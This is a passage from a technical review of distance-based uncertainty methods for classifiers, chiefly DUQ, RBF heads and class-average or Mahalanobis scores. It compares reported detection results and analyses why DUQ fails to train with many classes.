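| Ensemble of ten | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

DUQ ranked near the middle of the full list on all three tasks. It scored below the single softmax network on both dissimilar and similar images, but only the gap on similar images was larger than the variation between runs. Since DUQ also takes longer to train, these results give little reason to prefer it for photographs like these. Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for good results on every task, and DDU when only one network is practical. Their ImageNet comparison includes DDU but not DUQ.

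The ranking of methods depends heavily on how researchers train them. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, DDU has an AUROC of 0.638 in Postels and colleagues' tests and 0.899 in Hofman and colleagues'. DUQ has 0.766 in the first tests and 0.857 in the second, and the ensemble has 0.758 and 0.901. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still considers single-network methods attractive when answers have to be fast, but warns that their reliability depends on the network and its training.

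DUQ also did poorly on brain signals, where the familiar classes are hard to tell apart. Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, studied devices that use scalp electrodes to infer which movement a person is imagining. They trained networks on all but one type of movement and tested whether each method could detect the one left out. Monte Carlo dropout did best, and DUQ and DDU did worse than all the other methods. For many participants, the networks assigned higher uncertainty to familiar movements than to the unfamiliar one.

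Mixing ambiguity with unfamiliarity should hurt most in this situation, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DDU scores the two separately and also did poorly. Detection was better where the networks classified the familiar movements more accurately, much as Vaze and colleagues had found for photographs.

DUQ's best recent result is in active learning, in which a classifier chooses which examples people label next. Hofman and colleagues started with 1,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and let each method choose 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. Averaged over the rounds, accuracy was 82.4% with DUQ, 84.3% with an ensemble, and 79.4% with a softmax network that received random images. A softmax network that chose the images with the smallest gap between its top two classes reached 81.5%. Only one other single-network method did as well as DUQ.

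A score that mixes ambiguity with unfamiliarity may do less harm when it is used to choose which examples to label. Across the benchmark, choosing examples by total uncertainty, which includes ambiguity, usually worked at least as well as choosing by unfamiliarity alone. Hofman and colleagues suggest that labels near class boundaries are especially informative. Some of DUQ's advantage could also come from learning better from few images, since the ensembles outperformed the ordinary network even when the images were chosen at random.

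DUQ did not keep this advantage on tabular data. On artificial data with five classes, it averaged 80.3%, while a softmax network trained on randomly chosen examples averaged 87.5%. On measurements of printed capital letters, which have 26 classes, DUQ averaged 20.2% and the softmax network 93.4%. A gap that large means DUQ failed to learn the task, not merely that it chose poor examples. SNGP and two other methods also stayed below 30% on the letters, so the number of classes may not be the only cause.

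## Unstable training and the cost of many classes

DUQ trains well with ten classes but often fails with more. Postels and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, or on semantic segmentation, the task of labeling every pixel of an image. They attribute the CIFAR-100 failure to noisy centroids. Simple arithmetic makes that explanation doubtful, but the relevant experiments don't isolate another cause. DUQ also needs a lot of memory with many classes, because each class has its own weight matrix.

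### Where DUQ failed

The tasks themselves were not too hard. On CIFAR-100, Postels and colleagues' softmax network reached 61.0% accuracy, and SNGP, which also has a distance-aware output layer, reached 61.1%. They tested segmentation on street scenes with 20 classes and measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. SNGP scored 0.519 and the softmax network scored 0.503.

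Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) had similar trouble with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, they reimplemented 19 methods on a pretrained ResNet-50. They left only DUQ out of the ImageNet results, citing "memory and stability issues", and tested it on CIFAR-10 instead. In the tests by Hofman and colleagues, DUQ failed even on printed letters, which have only 26 classes.

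### How noisy the centroids are

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 500 training images each. In a batch of 128, the size Postels and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, each class has an average of 12.8 images with ten classes and 1.28 with a hundred. One or two images give a poor estimate of a class average, but DUQ's centroids are moving averages over many batches. With momentum γ, a moving average has as much sampling noise as an ordinary average over (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) batches. For a momentum of 0.999, that is 1,999 batches, or about 2,560 images per class with a hundred classes. The typical error of a centroid is then the spread of its class divided by √2,560, or about 2% of the spread.

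The table gives this error for other settings, as a percentage of the class's spread. The second column shows the average age of the data in a centroid.

| Momentum | Average age | Error, 10 classes | Error, 100 classes | Error, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 999 steps | 0.6% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.99 | 99 steps | 2% | 6% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 9 steps | 6% | 20% | 64% |

These figures are based on drawing each image independently. In real training, each image appears once per pass through the data, which makes the noise even smaller.

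A 2% error has almost no effect on the kernel values. If the outputs of a class vary by one length scale (0.1 per entry), the error is 0.002 per entry, which adds 0.000004 to a mean squared difference of about 0.01 and lowers the kernel value by 0.02%.

The small number of training images doesn't change this conclusion. An average over 500 images may differ from the average over all possible images of the class, but the difference stays the same from step to step, so it doesn't make training unstable.

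Lowering the momentum to 0.99 on CIFAR-10 would test the noise explanation with little compute, because it makes the centroids as noisy as they are on CIFAR-100 at 0.999. If noise of this size stopped DUQ from converging on CIFAR-100, DUQ should then fail to converge on CIFAR-10 too. A momentum of 0.99 is within the range that van Amersfoort and colleagues usually use.

Noise is a more plausible cause in segmentation, even though each batch contains far more labeled examples. Postels and colleagues used batches of four images of 400 by 640 pixels, or about a million pixels in total and 50,000 per class. But the pixels of a single train look much alike, and most batches contain no train. Suppose a train appears in one batch out of 50 and fills 50,000 pixels when it does. The running count for the train class is then about 1,000, and each appearance adds 0.001 × 50,000 = 50 to it. Each appearance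 therefore moves the class's centroid about 5% of the way towards the features of that one train, whereas the centroid of a class with the same number of pixels in every batch moves 0.1% of the way per batch. The train centroid effectively averages about 40 appearances, so its error is about 16% of the variation between appearances.

### Centroids that lag behind the features

A high momentum suppresses noise but makes the centroids lag behind the current features. At a momentum of 0.999, they reflect features from about 1,000 steps earlier, or 2.6 passes through CIFAR-100. This lag is the same with ten classes as with a hundred, because it depends only on the number of steps.

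Running counts that start too high can prolong the influence of a centroid's random starting position. In van Amersfoort's code, the counts start at about 13 to suit ten classes, and the starting position loses half of its weight after 693 steps. With a hundred classes, the same count gives the starting position ten times too much weight, and its influence takes about 2,400 steps, or six passes through the data, to fall by half.

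Still, prototypes lagging behind the features should not alone prevent learning. Mettes and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 in the extreme case, where the prototypes are fixed before training and never follow the features.

Hofman and colleagues' experiments on tabular data support the same conclusion. On the data with five classes, the training set never exceeded 1,600 examples and a batch could hold 4,096, so each of the 100 passes was a single step. After 100 steps at a momentum of 0.999, a centroid keeps 90% of its starting position if the running counts start near the number of examples in a batch. DUQ still averaged 80.3% accuracy. On the letters, the first round of training had about 800 steps, so slow centroids could have reduced accuracy, but later rounds had up to 8,600. DUQ averaged 20.2% accuracy over eleven rounds, so at most two can have reached the 93% typical of a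 softmax network. Most of the failures therefore happened in rounds with more than enough steps for the centroids to catch up.

One result favors the opposite view. Valdenegro-Toro found that moving-average centroids did not converge when the training set was very small, and trained the centroids by gradient descent instead. Those runs had ten classes, so they don't show that having more classes makes the problem worse.

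### One right class against many wrong ones

For each image, DUQ's loss has one term for the right class and C − 1 terms for the wrong ones, where C is the number of classes. Early in training, when the network can't yet tell the classes apart, it gives them all about the same kernel value K. The loss is then

−log K − (C − 1) log(1 − K),

which is lowest at K = 1/C. With ten classes this corresponds to outputs 2.1 length scales from each centroid, and with a hundred classes 3.0 length scales. The pull towards the right centroid doesn't weaken with distance in this loss, so starting a little farther out should do no harm.

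The pull weakens for a different reason. The formula in the DUQ paper adds up the terms for all classes, but van Amersfoort's code averages them. Going from ten classes to a hundred therefore divides the pull of each image by ten. Each class also has only a tenth as many images in a batch, so the total pull on its own matrix falls to a hundredth. Weight decay stays the same, so it becomes a hundred times as strong relative to this pull.

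Having many classes could make training unstable as well as slow. Weight decay draws the outputs and centroids towards zero, but the push away from a wrong centroid grows without limit as an output approaches it. When there are many classes, almost every output in a given class's space comes from an input of another class, so strong decay would hold most outputs close to a wrong centroid, where the push is largest and changes fastest. The formulas allow this, but nobody has confirmed it in a trained network.

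Summing the terms, as in the paper's formula, avoids the extra division by C. But at the same learning rate, the steps are then 10 times as large as the code's with ten classes and 100 times as large with a hundred. Either way, settings that work for CIFAR-10 need retuning.

The gradient penalty also counts for more when there are more classes. The code adds it to the averaged loss, so a penalty weight of 0.5 is ten times as strong relative to the pull of the right class with a hundred classes as with ten. This probably doesn't explain Postels and colleagues' failure, though, because their tuned CIFAR-10 networks used a penalty weight of zero, and they may also have tried zero on CIFAR-100.

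Updates also become more erratic with more classes. With ten classes, a batch of 128 almost always includes every class. With a hundred, a given class is missing from 28% of batches, and with a thousand, from 88%. When a class is missing, its matrix receives only pushes. Scarce examples can't be the whole problem, because a softmax layer also gets few examples of each class per batch and still learns CIFAR-100. Unlike this layer, though, a softmax has no push that grows without limit.

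### Drift, tiny kernel values and the length scale

Three other difficulties of DUQ depend little on the number of classes. The first is the outward drift that weight decay has to stop. With a hundred classes instead of ten, there are 99 examples of other classes for each example of a given class, up from nine. But the push away from a wrong centroid fades so fast with distance that a small move offsets this elevenfold increase. An output 3.2 length scales from the centroid has to move only to about 3.9 to reduce the push by a factor of eleven.

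The second is that the gradient vanishes when kernel values round to zero at the start of training. This depends on the size of the initial outputs, not on the number of classes. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and a ResNet-18 has 512, which may change the size of the outputs, but Postels and colleagues did train DUQ with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

The third is the single length scale. Some classes vary more than others, and these differences are probably larger among a hundred classes than among ten. DUQ can learn a different scale for each class, though, because doubling a class's matrix and centroid has the same effect as halving its length scale. The value of 0.1 may still be a bad starting point, since van Amersfoort and colleagues chose it by comparing accuracy on datasets with ten classes.

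### A version that trained on ImageNet

*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports the most informative attempt with many classes. DUQ with a ResNet-50 at first failed on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the paper gives the gradient penalty as the suspected cause. DUQ then trained end to end on ImageNet with spectral normalization, a pretrained feature extractor and careful tuning.

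The paper measured detection on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes as drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-O, which contains classes that are not in ImageNet. The AUROC was 0.733 on ImageNet-R and 0.714 on ImageNet-O. Training only the output layer lowered these to 0.574 and 0.673, so the extractor had to adapt to the layer, especially to detect renditions.

This result shows that DUQ's kind of output layer can train with 1,000 classes, but not what had gone wrong before, because several things changed at once. A pretrained extractor could help with almost every suspected cause. Its features already separate the classes and move less during training, so the centroids lag less and fewer outputs start near a wrong centroid. In the same paper, DDU and the paper's own method, which both fit densities to the features of an already trained classifier, were more stable to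 train.

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) includes a method called DUQ-GP in its comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. GP stands for Gaussian process, which suggests that this variant has a different output layer. Its results are therefore not evidence that moving-average centroids work with a hundred classes.

Finding the cause would require changing one thing at a time in the failing CIFAR-100 setup: the momentum, the starting counts, the weight decay, the averaging of the loss, the penalty, and the extractor's starting weights.

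### Memory

With 512 features and 512 entries per centroid, each class's matrix has 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights. The table compares DUQ with smaller layers on the same features.

| Output layer | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full matrix for each class (DUQ) | 2.6 million | 26 million | 262 million |
| A matrix with 16 rows for each class | 82,000 | 820,000 | 8.2 million |
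| One full matrix for all classes | 262,000 | 262,000 | 262,000 |
| Plain distances | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear softmax layer | 5,000 | 51,000 | 513,000 |

The distance layers also store their centroids, at most 512 numbers per class. With a hundred classes, DUQ's output layer is already more than twice as large as its ResNet-18 feature extractor, which has about 11 million weights.

A larger extractor makes this worse. With the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 and 512 entries per centroid, each class needs about a million weights, so 1,000 classes need 1.05 billion, or 4.2 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. Training also stores a gradient for each weight, and usually an optimizer value too. With both, the total is 12.6 gigabytes. Training this layer alone would therefore exceed the 11 gigabytes of memory on the RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards that Mucsányi and colleagues used.

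For segmentation the weights are a minor problem, since there are only 20 classes, but the layer computes an output for every class at every position. At full resolution, a batch of four images of 400 by 640 pixels would need about 10 billion numbers, or 42 gigabytes. Reducing the grid eightfold in each direction would lower this to 0.7 gigabytes.

### Sharing or shrinking the matrices

A matrix with 16 rows reduces the memory to 1/32, but the classifier then accepts any input within an unbounded tube around each prototype, as it does with Habib Zadeh and colleagues' narrow matrices.

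A single full matrix shared by all classes avoids the tube as long as it doesn't map any direction to zero. If the feature extractor ends in a linear layer, the shared matrix can merge into that layer, which leaves plain distances between features and centroids. Without separate matrices, the distance calculation can no longer leave out a feature for one class while using it for another, or shrink distances only for a class whose examples vary a lot. Training a separate length scale for each class restores the second ability and adds one parameter per class.

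The best evidence for sharing one feature space across classes comes from outside DUQ. Yang and colleagues' network learned its prototypes by gradient descent, measured plain distances in a single feature space, and matched a softmax on 3,755 Chinese characters. Distance layers can therefore handle thousands of classes, so DUQ's problems more likely come from the parts that only it has: the separate yes-or-no questions, the moving averages, the separate matrices and the gradient penalty.

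### Recomputing the centroids

Another remedy is to compute each centroid from the whole training set once per pass. This would remove the sampling noise and reduce the average lag from 2.6 passes to about half a pass. Training need not take longer, because van Amersfoort's code already runs every batch through the network a second time to update the moving averages. But the centroids would stay fixed during each pass and then jump, so the features would have to adjust to new targets all at once.

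Part of the lag is avoidable even with moving averages. Because the matrix Wₖ multiplies every feature vector of the class, the average output equals Wₖ times the average feature vector. One can therefore keep a moving average f̄ₖ of the features and compute the centroid as Wₖf̄ₖ with the current matrix. The squared distance becomes

‖Wₖ(f − f̄ₖ)‖²,

which lags only behind changes in the extractor. DUQ instead averages the outputs, so its centroids also reflect old versions of the matrix.

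Both changes address noise and lag, which, judging by the arithmetic, are probably not the main problem on CIFAR-100. They might help more with rare classes in segmentation.

### Harmonic loss

Some of DUQ's settings exist only because its kernel has a fixed length scale. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, use a loss without one. If dₖ is the distance from the features to the prototype of class k, the probability of the class is

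pₖ = dₖ^(−β) / Σⱼ dⱼ^(−β),

and the loss is −log p_y for the right class y. The exponent β sets how strongly the nearest prototype dominates. Doubling all distances changes nothing, because the same factor appears above and below the line. Training therefore gains nothing by pushing everything outwards, which is what causes the drift in DUQ. The loss reaches zero when the features coincide with the right prototype, whereas a linear softmax layer can always lower its loss a little further by increasing its weights.

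With many classes, the exponent β has to be large. Suppose the right prototype is at a distance of 1 and all others are at 2. With β = 2, the right class gets a probability of 0.31 if there are ten classes but only 0.04 if there are a hundred, because the contributions of the wrong classes add up. With β = 20, it gets 0.9999 even with a hundred classes.

Baek and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with this loss. A language model is also a classifier, because it chooses the next piece of text from a fixed vocabulary, which in GPT-2 has about 50,000 entries. Distance layers can evidently train with far more classes than DUQ has been trained with. Baek and colleagues report that the loss makes representations easier to interpret, reduces the data needed to generalize, and lessens grokking, a long delay between fitting the training data and doing well on new data.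 *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* notes that research on the loss has so far been limited in scope.

None of these benefits concerns rejection, and the lack of a scale makes rejection harder. A classifier could reject inputs whose distance to the nearest prototype exceeds a threshold. The loss is the same for a class whose examples lie 1 from their own prototype and 10 from the others as for a class whose examples lie 10 and 100 away. A single threshold would be too loose for the first class or too strict for the second, so each class would need its own, chosen using held-out familiar inputs.

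### Prototypes in a hidden layer

Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, designed a prototype layer for tasks on which DUQ fails or doesn't apply. They tested it on image classification, segmentation and estimating depth from a single image, a task with no classes. The prototypes are in a hidden layer just before the output and don't represent classes, so the designer can choose how many to use. With 100 prototypes and 512 features, the layer stores 51,200 numbers whether the task has ten classes or a thousand.

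The layer first computes the similarity between the feature vector and each prototype. Franchi and colleagues chose cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, because they expected unbounded distances inside a network to make training unstable. An exponential function then sharpens the similarities, and a linear layer turns them into class scores or depths.

Training adds three terms to the usual loss. The first rewards distance between the prototypes so that they don't all become equal. However, this reward can be increased without changing the angles between prototypes, since doubling the length of every prototype doubles it. The second term keeps the features from relying on a single prototype. The third trains a small additional network to predict the error on each example, rescaled so that the smallest error in the batch is 0 and the largest is 1. The same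 error can therefore have different targets in different batches. If the smallest error is 0, an error of 2 has a target of 1 when it is the largest in the batch and 0.2 when the largest is 10.

The method uses no gradient penalty or spectral normalization. Franchi and colleagues argue that strictly limiting how much a network can stretch distances makes feature collapse worse. They cite a theorem that the smaller this limit is, the closer a function of random Gaussian inputs stays to its average. But multiplying all the features by ten raises the limit tenfold without making any two inputs easier or harder to tell apart, so the theorem is weak evidence about collapse. They also acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that familiar and unfamiliar inputs get different features.

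Franchi and colleagues report results competitive with deep ensembles on all three tasks. However, the uncertainty score is the predicted error, and a network learns to predict errors only where it has examples. On the two crescents of points, the score at first indicated low confidence only between the two classes, much like a softmax. Confidence fell around the outside of the data only after a second round of training on artificial outliers. An RBF layer is attractive for rejection because its confidence falls with distance even where the network has seen no examples. This layer extends prototypes to segmentation and depth but loses that property.

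## Radial basis layers and prototypes on pretrained features

Many of DUQ's difficulties come from training its distance layer and feature extractor together. With a large pretrained model, one can freeze the extractor and train only the output layer. On these frozen features, a trained RBF layer rejects unfamiliar inputs better than a threshold on the largest softmax probability does. Measuring the distance to each class's average feature vector requires no training and usually works even better.

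### What is left to learn

Most of the image experiments use DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without labels, or CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Their features are more likely to distinguish dogs from cats than those of a model trained only to separate cats from trucks and airplanes. Khanna, Ling and colleagues expect less feature collapse for this reason, though they found no thorough study of the question (*Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, 2025). The unfamiliar images in these tests may be new only to the output layer, since the pretrained model may have seen many like them.

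When the features are frozen, a distance layer has little to learn beyond the class averages, which can be computed in a single pass through the data. DUQ's centroids end up close to the class averages, and *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* describes the prototypes of a harmonic-loss layer as converging to class centers too.

DUQ also trains a matrix for each class, and the Mahalanobis distance has the same form:

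(f − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μₖ) = ‖W(f − μₖ)‖², with W = Σ^(−1/2).

Here μₖ is the average feature vector of class k, and Σ is the within-class covariance. *MahaVar* (2026) describes the usual rule, which treats an input as familiar if it is close to at least one class mean by this measure. DUQ learns its matrices by gradient descent on a classification loss, while the Mahalanobis distance uses a matrix computed directly from the training features. Training a layer is worthwhile only if it rejects unfamiliar inputs better than this formula does.

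### How stacked RBF layers lose a class

Khanna and colleagues stack several RBF layers, so that the head can reshape the features before the final comparison. A hidden layer computes the kernel values of its centers and adds them up with weights:

sⱼ = exp(−βⱼ‖x − cⱼ‖²), output = Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ,

where x is the input to the layer, βⱼ equals 1/2σ² and aⱼ is a trained vector. The last layer has one prototype per class and outputs the kernel values themselves. The loss asks a separate yes-or-no question for each class, as in DUQ, but gradient descent trains everything, including the centers and widths.

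Without further measures, such a network learns to place hidden centers near every class but one. Inputs from the remaining class are far from all the centers, so their kernel values are about 0 and the layer outputs the zero vector. The last layer places that class's prototype at zero, and the network classifies all its training examples correctly. But unfamiliar inputs are also far from all the centers, so the network assigns them to that remaining class with full confidence.

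Suppose there is one feature, with cats at 0 and trucks at 4. The hidden layer has a single center at 4, with β = 0.5 and a weight of 1, so it outputs 1 for a truck and exp(−8), or about 0.0003, for a cat. With the truck prototype at 1 and the cat prototype at 0, the last layer classifies both correctly. For a chest X-ray at −50, the hidden layer outputs 0, which matches the cat prototype exactly, so the last layer classifies the X-ray as a cat.

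### The depression signal and the width penalty

To prevent this, Khanna and colleagues pass an extra number from layer to layer, which they call depression. It starts at 1 and falls if the input is far from every center in some layer. After layer ℓ it is

Dₗ = maxⱼ sⱼ · min(1.05 · Dₗ₋₁, 1).

Every layer, including the last, multiplies its kernel values by min(1.05 · Dₗ₋₁, 1). The factor of 1.05 lets the signal recover slightly. In the example, the signal for a cat is 0.0003 after the hidden layer, so its final score is at most 0.00035 and its loss is about 8. Training can reduce this loss by placing a hidden center near the cats. Cats then score highly, while the signal for the X-ray is practically zero.

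The signal did not work on its own, because training produced at least one extremely wide kernel in each layer. With β = 0.00001, a center 50 units away still has a kernel value of 0.975, so the signal stays near 1 even for the X-ray. The loss does not penalize such kernels, because the training data contain no unfamiliar inputs.

Khanna and colleagues therefore multiply each hidden kernel value by β/β₀, where β₀ is the starting value of β. If β₀ was 0.5, the wide kernel's factor is 0.00002. The idea comes from the Gaussian density, whose peak gets lower as the curve gets wider. Multiplying by β alone made training unstable, but the ratio starts at 1 and so doesn't disturb early training. As a side effect, a kernel that becomes narrower than it was at the start gets a factor above 1, so the signal can recover by more than 5% in one layer.

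The signal shrinks with each layer, which limits how deep the network can be. If the largest kernel value is 0.5 in every layer, the signal is 0.07 after four layers and 0.0015 after ten. Each layer's kernel values are multiplied by the signal, so the gradients shrink too. Khanna and colleagues compare this to the vanishing gradients of older squashing units. A four-layer network on raw MNIST pixels still reached more than 97.5% accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.95 for separating MNIST digits from clothing pictures and the same for old Japanese characters. But with few layers and no convolutions, the network could not learn good features for photographs, so Khanna and colleagues used it as a head on pretrained models.

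### Results on DINOv2 features

The RBF heads had four layers, or five for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, with 50 centers in each hidden layer. The table gives each method's AUROC, using frozen DINOv2 features, for separating familiar images from near-unfamiliar ones, which resemble them. For CIFAR-10, the near-unfamiliar images include CIFAR-100. Of the methods in the table, only the RBF head replaces the ordinary classifier.

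| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 0.867 | 0.839 | 0.791 | 0.678 |
| Generalized entropy of the softmax shares | 0.970 | 0.884 | 0.880 | 0.702 |
| Multi-layer RBF head | 0.960 | 0.892 | 0.902 | 0.788 |
| Distance to nearby training examples | 0.956 | 0.914 | 0.815 | 0.775 |
| Distance to the class average | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.926 | 0.836 |
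| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.983 | 0.952 | 0.948 | 0.838 |

The RBF head beat the largest softmax probability everywhere, but the plain distance to the class average beat the RBF head in every column. Across all 16 comparisons, including the tests with CLIP features and with less similar images, relative Mahalanobis distance beat the RBF head in 14 and the plain distance beat it in 13. All the exceptions used CLIP features.

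The RBF head was also less accurate than the ordinary classifier on CIFAR-100. It classified 85.3% of the images correctly with DINOv2 features, compared with 87.6% for the ordinary classifier, and 76.0% with CLIP features, compared with 79.1%. The loss was smaller on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet-1K with DINOv2 features the RBF head was slightly more accurate (78.6% against 77.9%).

Khanna and colleagues conclude that RBF layers are inherently better than linear ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The second row of the table casts doubt on this, because it shows that much of the weakness came from the score rather than the linear layer. Generalized entropy uses the same softmax shares as the first row but takes the small ones into account. On CIFAR-10, this change alone raised the AUROC from 0.867 to 0.970, above that of the RBF head.

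Rounding may be part of the reason. In the supplement to *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, using the largest softmax share as the score gives a false-positive rate of exactly 100% in 14 of 16 tests. This would happen if the rate counts the familiar images rejected when the classifier rejects 95% of the unfamiliar ones, and if the largest share rounds to 1 for more than 5% of the unfamiliar images. The classifier would then have to reject images with the highest possible score, and therefore every familiar image too.

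The choice of extractor mattered about as much as the choice of score. With a frozen ResNet-18 trained to classify ImageNet, the RBF head's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.889 instead of 0.960. But a broader pretrained model was not always better. On ImageNet-1K, the AUROC was 0.720 with CLIP features and 0.743 with features from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

The best evidence for the RBF head comes from an experiment that varied head depth. Khanna and colleagues trained heads with one to four layers on CLIP features of CIFAR-10. Adding layers lowered the AUROC of ReLU heads and slightly raised that of RBF heads. They suspect that feature collapse can occur within a ReLU head even when the extractor is frozen. But they scored the ReLU heads by the largest softmax probability, so deeper heads may also have done worse because these probabilities moved closer to 1.

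### What relative Mahalanobis distance ignores

The winning score subtracts a second Mahalanobis distance, which is measured between the input and the average of all training examples, using their overall covariance. Suppose cats are centered at (−5, 0) and trucks at (5, 0), both classes are equally common, and each has a variance of 1 in both features. The overall variance is then 26 in the first feature and 1 in the second.

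| Input | Distance to the cats | Distance to all examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat at (−5, 0) | 0 | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| Between the classes at (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Unusual in the second feature, at (−5, 5) | 25 | 25.96 | −0.96 |

The last input is five standard deviations from anything in the training data, yet it gets the same score as a perfect cat. The second feature varies no more between classes than within them, so the subtraction cancels it. With C classes, the score depends on at most C − 1 combinations of the features, so for CIFAR-10 it depends on at most nine combinations of DINOv2's 768 features.

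Ignoring the features that cancel probably helps with photographs, because many features vary for reasons unrelated to the class. It could be a serious weakness with a broken camera or a corrupted file, if the damage shows up only in those features. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the kernels in the first layer of an RBF head use every direction. The image collections in these tests don't show how often this difference matters.

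Other variants also compute everything from stored features. MahaVar adds the variance of an input's distances to the different classes, because a familiar input tends to be close to one class and far from the rest. The MahaVar paper also describes Mahalanobis++, an earlier method that first rescales all feature vectors to the same length. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) uses a small labeled set to compute class prototypes from several hidden layers of a frozen network.

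### Class averages for network traffic

Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, tested whether prototype training improves rejection. Their classifier identifies the application behind encrypted network traffic from the sizes, directions and timing of packets. They trained the feature extractor on this traffic instead of using a large pretrained model, but froze it before comparing four rejection scores. Three applications, including Microsoft Teams, were absent from training.

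| Score | AUROC | Unknown traffic accepted at the 95% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 0.855 | 55.9% |
| Energy | 0.896 | 36.1% |
| Cosine similarity to the nearest prototype | 0.929 | 35.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.935 | 32.8% |

The acceptance rates varied by 10 to 12 percentage points across the 15 runs, so the last three rows are practically tied. The energy score, log Σ exp(zₖ), uses the raw class scores before the softmax and no prototypes. As with DINOv2, the clearest finding is that the largest softmax share is a poor score.

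Rejection by prototype distance improved when Sharma and colleagues removed from training all the losses that pull examples of the same class together and push classes apart. The AUROC rose from 0.919 to 0.949, and the share of unknown traffic accepted fell from 34.1% to 25.2%. Across five versions of the network, the AUROC tended to be lower when the known classes were farther apart (correlation −0.88). Sharma and colleagues suggest that classes spread farther apart cover more of the feature space, so unknown traffic is more likely to land near one of them.

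The correlation is weak evidence for that explanation, because it rests on five networks that also differed in other ways. The data contain only 15 applications, and the feature space has 256 dimensions, so most of the space stays empty however far apart the classes are. Removing the losses is a more direct test. Its result agrees with Ray's finding that the center loss lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10, but not with the gains Chen and colleagues reported for prototype losses on aircraft.

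### Combining class averages with a classifier

Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, use distances to check a trained classifier. They freeze BioCLIP-2, a model pretrained on images of living things, and train a two-layer ReLU head on its features. They also average the features of each class and compute the distance dₖ from a new image to each average. A softmax over the values 1/dₖ gives one set of shares, u, and the head gives another, v. With n classes, the score is

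(1 − J(u, v)) · (1 − H(u)/log n) · (1 − H(v)/log n).

J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. H is the entropy. An image therefore scores highly only if both sets of shares favor one class and they agree.

Unlike the confidence of a softmax over squared distances, this score shrinks far from the data, because the inverse distances become nearly equal. If the distances to three class averages are 1, 2 and 2, the factor containing H(u) is 0.027. If they are 10, 11 and 11, it is 0.000008. The absolute size does not matter if the score is used only to rank images or choose a threshold.

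Huo and colleagues trained one classifier on ten groups of African animals and another on 18 groups of animals relevant to Sweden. The unknown animals included zebras, giraffes and baboons.

| Score | AUROC, African | AUROC, Swedish |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 0.931 | 0.912 |
| PostMax | 0.942 | 0.806 |
| NNGuide | 0.929 | 0.978 |
| ViM | 0.935 | 0.943 |
| Class averages and classifier combined | 0.934 | 0.954 |

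PostMax rescales the raw scores by the size of the features, and NNGuide weights the classifier's confidence by the distance to nearby training images. Each performed best on one dataset but not on the other. Huo and colleagues recommend their own score for its consistency, but ViM, which also combines features with raw scores, was at least as consistent. Adding class averages improved on the softmax share by 0.041 on the Swedish data and 0.003 on the African data.

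Two other studies from 2026 support simple scores on stored features. *RSAJEV* (2026) classifies remote-sensing images and tests rejection with 20 known and 10 unknown classes. The AUROC was 0.963 for the trained head, 0.991 for cosine similarity to prototypes, and 0.994 for Mahalanobis distance. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tries to recognize individual dwarf statues, many of them nearly identical, and to reject statues that are not in its collection. With features from DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2, similarity to the best-matching photograph gave an AUROC of 0.926. Using the best match's margin over competing matches raised this to 0.959. At a threshold that accepted 90% of known statues, it also cut the share of unknown statues accepted from 21.6% to 7.7%. The largest kernel value of an RBF layer does not include this margin.

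### RBF heads when classes arrive over time

In continual learning, a classifier learns new groups of classes one after another, often without access to the old examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (Udayangani, Salim and colleagues, 2026) uses an RBF head on a frozen vision transformer with small trained add-ons. Each feature passes separately through a row of evenly spaced Gaussian kernels, and a linear layer combines the results, so the kernels don't measure distance to a class prototype. A change to one part of a feature's range then has little effect on the rest, which helps the head retain older classes.

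On 200 bird species, replacing a linear head with the RBF head raised the AUROC from 0.788 to 0.820 and accuracy from 68.0% to 78.4%, averaged over three ways of dividing the species into groups. An ordinary multi-layer head with as many parameters as the RBF head reached an AUROC of only 0.712, so the gain did not come from size alone.

With five groups of species, class averages were worse at rejection than the RBF head, with an AUROC of 0.778 compared with 0.835, although accuracy was almost equal. This is the clearest result in favor of a trained head, but the default score in these tests was the largest softmax probability. If the class averages were also scored this way, the softmax discarded their absolute distances, which are their main advantage for rejection.

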